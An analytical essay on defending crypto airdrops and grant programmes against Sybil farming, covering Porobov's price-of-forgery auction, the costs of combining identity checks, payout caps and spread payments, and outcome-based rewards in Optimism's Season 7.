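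Reputation protects buyers best where providers expect repeat business. In the x402 data, fewer than 3% of buyers made another payment in the month after the 90-day period. A provider whose customers rarely return has little future profit to lose by cheating, so a limit on each payment will protect buyers better than a high score.

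## How can a platform measure its defences and set its rewards to match?

A limit on payments deters farming only if it is lower than the cost of getting a fake account past the platform's checks. Most platforms don't know that cost, so Porobov proposes paying their attackers, who do know it, to reveal it.

### Paying fake accounts to give themselves up

Porobov suggests an auction:

1. The platform sets aside a pool of money and offers a small sum, say $1, to any verified account that declares itself fake. Whoever accepts loses the account for good.
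2. If few accounts accept within a set period, such as a day, the platform raises the offer by a fixed percentage.
3. When the number of claims in one period passes a threshold, the platform assumes that somebody is cashing in a whole farm. It records the current offer as the price of forgery.
4. The platform then makes a much lower offer and starts raising it again, to find out whether the price has changed.

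The threshold allows for stray claims. *Benefits of using Price of forgery in Gitcoin*, which describes the method at greater length for an organisation that runs rounds of matched donations, says to expect some in every period from people who are curious, make a mistake or have had their accounts hacked.

*Informant* (2007) proposes a similar scheme, in which one identity puts down a deposit and names a second identity, which receives both the deposit and a reward. An operator who controls both identities gets the deposit back and keeps the reward, but reveals that the two are linked. An honest person with one account would have to trust somebody else with the deposit. An auction finds the lowest reward an operator will accept for revealing the link.

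Porobov's formula for the price is

price = *c* + (*F* + *P*)/*n*

where *c* is the cost of forging one more account, *F* the attacker's fixed costs, *P* the profit that makes the attack worth the trouble, and *n* the number of accounts the attacker can cash in. This is the farmer's profit formula rearranged. The platform controls *n*, because a pool of *S* dollars can pay for only *S*/price accounts. Substituting this for *n* gives

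price = *c*/(1 − (*F* + *P*)/*S*)

Suppose forging an account costs $5, setting up costs $2,000, and the attacker wants a profit of at least $1,000:

| Pool | Price at which the attacker claims | Accounts cashed in |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 or less | Never | None |
| $4,000 | $20.00 | 200 |
| $10,000 | $7.14 | 1,400 |
| $100,000 | $5.15 | 19,400 |

The check looks nearly four times as secure with a $4,000 pool as with a $100,000 pool, so a platform that tests with a small pool and then launches a large airdrop will overestimate its security. *Benefits of using Price of forgery in Gitcoin* recommends starting with $500 to $1,000 and raising the pool in steps, up to the amount an attacker could take from the platform.

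A large prize can also make a different kind of attack worthwhile. Suppose operators can rent accounts for $30 each, or spend $50,000 developing a tool that forges them for $1 each. Nobody would build the tool for a $10,000 pool, so the auction price would be $30. For a $1 million pool, the tool would bring the price down to about $1.05, even before anyone improves the tool.

The price of rented accounts can instead rise with the number needed. In the earlier renting example, 500 people would rent out their accounts for $3 each, but finding 4,000 took $15 each. An auction with a threshold of 200 claims would record about $3 and miss the higher cost of a big farm. The platform should therefore record how many accounts appear at each offer, not just a single price.

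### How far can a platform trust the result?

Honest users may sell their accounts too. If 100,000 people have verified accounts and 0.5% of them would give theirs up for $10, the platform gets 500 claims and pays $5,000 without finding a farm. These claims are still somewhat informative, since somebody who would sell an account for $10 might also rent it out for the same amount. But each of these people has only one account to sell, so the claims don't show that one operator could assemble thousands.

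Attackers may also wait for a better offer. An operator who can forge accounts for $5 has no reason to accept $6 today if the offer will be $7 tomorrow, unless a rival might empty the pool first. If no rival would claim below $12, the operator can wait until the offer is close to $12. The auction therefore works best when several operators compete and don't know one another's costs.

An operator may also earn more by keeping the accounts than by revealing them. *Informant* includes a proof that playing its game is worthwhile only for a Sybil attacker with a low opportunity cost, meaning one who gives up little by revealing the accounts. If a rented identity can earn $120 across 20 sites, its operator won't give it up for $30. This matters less for accounts that software can produce in any quantity, because the operator can replace them.

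The price of beating a defence can fall overnight when somebody finds a new technique. A bounty pool that stays open could serve as an alarm, since the first person with the technique might use it to claim the money. But if a $1 million airdrop opens the same day as a $10,000 pool, that person will probably target the airdrop. If the platform has raised its rewards because of last month's measurement, it is then worse off than if it hadn't measured at all.

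Porobov defends paying attackers by comparing the auction to a bug bounty, in which a company pays people who find security flaws. The comparison is only partly right, because a company running a bug bounty learns how the attack works and can fix the flaw, while the auction reveals only the attacker's price. Paying for fake accounts could also encourage identity theft if the check relies on documents.

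The method is still a proposal. Upala, Porobov's project, has a contract on the Gnosis blockchain, but no auction price seems to have been published. According to Gitcoin's *Upala Price-of-forgery digital identity*, 30 people gave the project $118, and a matching fund added $3,577. If all that money had gone into one pool, the attacker in the example above would have claimed only at about $27, more than five times the cost of forging an account.

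LayerZero's deal for farmers who reported their own addresses is the closest thing to a field trial. The farmers gave up 85% of their allocations, which went to other users, according to crypto.news, so the deal cost LayerZero little. But LayerZero made only one offer, to people who had already paid for their accounts and feared getting nothing. Their response shows how likely they thought they were to be caught, but it is weak evidence of what a new account would cost.

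A platform can also look up what fake accounts sell for. The University of Cambridge index of phone verification tracks prices and available stock every day, without anyone having to fund a pool. Demand can change these prices quickly. In the 30 days before national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. The index covers only phone checks, but a platform could buy a few accounts that have passed its other checks and see whether they work. For most platforms, checking market prices in these ways would be a more practical start than an auction.

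### Do the prices of several checks add up?

Porobov says forging an identity with three independent verifications costs roughly the sum of their prices. Gitcoin's designers had the same idea, and *Knowledge Transfer* proposes a personhood score in dollars that grows as a user connects more credentials, which Gitcoin calls stamps. *The limits of Sybil defense (and how composability might help)*, which answers criticism of Upala, says requiring six stamps would be the same as requiring the sum of their prices.

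Adding up the prices of passing each check gives the attacker's total cost only if nothing bought for one check helps with another. Suppose the separate prices are $30 for an iris scan, $25 for a document check and $5 for an established phone number, or $60 in total. The attacker could instead hire one person to pass all three checks with their own eyes, passport and phone. If that person charges $30 for the first check and $3 for each of the others, the attacker pays only $36. Stolen documents also lower the total, since one set of passport scans can get past every service that asks for a passport.

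Even phone checks on different platforms can share the cost of a single SIM card. Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge study, notes that one card can serve hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the cost of the card by selling verifications for popular apps such as Facebook, and profit from the rest. A single card may therefore be behind accounts on five social networks that a platform treats as five separate pieces of evidence.

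Checks can also cost more to beat together than separately if the evidence for them has to match. A stolen passport might cost $5 and a convincing fake selfie $5, but a selfie that matches the passport could cost $20. This makes forgery harder, but it doesn't help when an attacker pays a real person to pass the checks, because that person's face and passport already match.

*Insights from GR15 Identity analysis* found only a low correlation, in Gitcoin's fifteenth funding round, between the bonus donors earned for the stamps in their Gitcoin Passport and whether Gitcoin's algorithms labelled them as Sybil accounts. If each stamp made an account much more expensive to forge, the number of excluded accounts should have fallen steadily as the bonus rose, but it didn't. Among excluded users, 58% had a Passport. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many honest donors had one,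 and the algorithms may have mislabelled some of the excluded users.

The safest approach is to measure the whole set of checks as if it were one check, with its own pool of money. *Benefits of using Price of forgery in Gitcoin* recommends this for combinations of checks, but it also suggests splitting the money between separate pools if an attacker has to pass every check. Splitting it would give misleading results, because smaller pools make each check look more expensive to forge and adding up the results counts shared costs more than once.

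### Spending $1 million

Gitcoin's *Building Sybil Resistance using Cost of Forgery* proposes capping what each user can receive at the price of forgery. Suppose a platform wants to give away $1 million, and 100,000 honest people apply. The next table uses invented prices for each set of checks. It assumes that 2% of honest people fail or abandon the phone check, 15% of the rest fail or abandon the document check, and half of those who remain fail or abandon the iris scan. The cap is set at half the price of forgery, in case the price falls.

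| Checks required | Price of forging the set | Cap per account | Honest users paid | Total paid to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | $1 | $0.50 | 98,000 | $49,000 |
| Phone and document | $12 | $6 | 83,300 | $499,800 |
| Phone, document and iris scan | $30 | $15 | 41,650 | $624,750 |

The platform can't spend its whole budget under any of these caps. The document check seems worthwhile, because it excludes 14,700 people but allows payments twelve times as large. The iris scan is harder to justify, because honest users receive another $125,000 in total but 41,650 people who would have received $6 each now get nothing.

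The platform can avoid this choice by paying $6 to everyone who passes the first two checks and another $9 to those who also pass the iris scan. Honest users then receive $874,650 in total, and those who refuse the scan still get their $6. An operator still loses money, paying $12 to collect $6 or $30 to collect $15.

The number of honest users lost depends a lot on who supplies the selfie check. In a test of five systems with nearly 4,000 volunteers, one wrongly rejected 53.1% of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective*. With that system, about 52,000 of the 98,000 people who passed the phone check would fail the selfie check, instead of 14,700.

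A check can reject many honest people and still let fakes through. The US Department of Homeland Security tested seven systems for checking identity documents in 2025. Only one met the target for keeping out false documents, and a different one met the target for accepting real ones, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. The department's Vemury also warned that people may give up when a check becomes difficult, according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*. A platform that counts every failed or abandoned attempt as a blocked fake will overestimate how well its checks work.

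Gitcoin responded by asking less of its donors. After it tested attacks on its own system, *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20* concluded that the burden on users could be lighter, but acknowledged that other attacks might have worked better. By the twenty-third round, donors no longer needed to collect stamps. According to *GG23 Sybil Resistance Strategy*, Gitcoin instead used a model to analyse their transaction histories, and donors who gave to the same sets of projects counted for less. This is much easier for established users, but newcomers with short histories have less influence and can't increase it by uploading a document.

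### One payment or twelve?

A platform can pay each user more in total if it spreads the payments out and keeps looking for fake accounts. Suppose it requires a phone number and a document, and pays the 83,300 honest users $1 a month for a year. That costs up to $999,600, nearly the whole budget. A single payment of $12 would equal the price of forgery, so fake accounts would be profitable if forgery were any cheaper than estimated.

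If the platform has a 10% chance of detecting each fake account before every monthly payment, an operator can expect to collect

0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹² = $6.46

per account, a little over half of the $12 it cost. With a single payment after one such check, the operator could expect $10.80. Spreading the payments therefore gives about the same protection as the $6 cap, while offering honest users twice as much.

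Repeated checks also hurt some honest users. If the platform wrongly excludes 0.5% of them each month, about 4,900 will have lost their place by the end of the year, and the average honest user will receive $11.62. The calculation also assumes that each monthly check is a new chance to detect a fake account. If the platform keeps examining the same evidence, an account that passes the first check will probably pass the others, and the operator's expected income will be closer to $10.80.

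Monthly payments also limit the damage if the price of forgery suddenly falls. If a tool that forges accounts for $2 appears after three months, the platform still has three quarters of the budget and can change its checks. With a single upfront payment, it would already have spent the whole budget.

The cap has to apply to everything an account can earn before its operator has to pay for it again. If a forged account costs $12 and lasts a year, a reward of $6 a month would earn its operator $72. If operators rent accounts by the month, the monthly reward should be below the monthly rent. Other platforms' rewards count too, because an operator who has already recovered the $12 elsewhere can profit from even a small payment. With a cap of half the price, an operator can recover the full price if just one other platform pays as much.

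### Paying for results instead of activity

Airdrops often reward transactions, which cost little to produce and may stop when the reward does. The Block reported that daily messages on LayerZero fell by 90% after many airdrop farmers left the network. Much of that traffic had evidently come from people expecting the airdrop.

Counting verified people is better, but a developer can pay verified people to use an app. In April 2025 World's developer began a pilot that rewarded app makers according to how many people with a World ID used their apps. Blockworks' *Sam Altman’s World launches Mini Apps 1.2, lets devs build-to-earn* reported a pool of $300,000 and a maximum of $25,000 per week for a top app. If such a scheme pays $2 per user, a developer can pay people $1 each to open a worthless app and keep the other dollar, even though every user is real and unique.

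From February to July 2025, the Optimism network's Season 7 programme tried to pay for results by rewarding developers whose apps brought activity to Optimism and related blockchains. Open Source Observer's *S7* explains that each app was scored on the value of the tokens held in it, its transactions, the network fees it generated and its monthly users. User numbers had little weight because the number of addresses is a poor guide to the number of people.

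Some of these measures cost much more to fake than others. To qualify, an app needed 1,000 transactions from 420 addresses on at least ten days within 180 days, which a simple script could produce. To earn rewards for the value it held, it had to hold an average of at least $1 million. A developer could deposit that much of their own money and withdraw it later, losing about $4,200 a month in interest at 5% a year. That is a serious expense for a small app, but worth paying if the reward is larger.

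The scoring also measured retention as the smaller of this month's figure and last month's. An app that held $1 million in one month and nothing in the next would score zero for retention, so a faker would have to leave the money in place for longer.

Network fees are a safe measure for setting rewards only if the reward is smaller than the fee, even though nobody gets the fees back. Optimism's rewards averaged the equivalent of about 540 ETH a month, while the funded apps directly generated 131 ETH in fees in June. If fees alone had determined the rewards, a developer could at first have made pointless transactions and collected about four times their cost. Combining several measures makes this harder, though a limit on the reward per app would give developers a reason to split one app into two.

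The results were mixed. By July the programme had awarded 6.6 million of Optimism's OP tokens to 200 of 325 applicants. Between January and June, the average value held in participating apps rose by $800 million, or 21%, and their transactions rose by 29%. But Uniswap and Morpho together brought in more than $1 billion, while the value in the other apps fell by $235 million overall. Some of the gain probably came from unfunded apps on the same networks, since the funded apps' share of the value held there rose from 84% to 93%.

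It is unclear how much of this growth the rewards caused. *S7 ROI Summary & Learnings* warns that the figures show only correlation, and cites the programme's "unclear ROI" as the reason for drastic cuts. The budget for apps fell from 8 million OP to 1.35 million in the following season. There seems to be no published estimate of how much activity developers faked, so we can't tell from this programme whether its measures kept farmers out.

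A platform could test whether its rewards bring lasting gains by choosing at random which borderline apps to fund, then tracking both the funded and unfunded apps after the payments end. If the funded apps keep no more users or deposits than the others, the platform is paying for activity it would have had anyway, whether or not any of it was fake.
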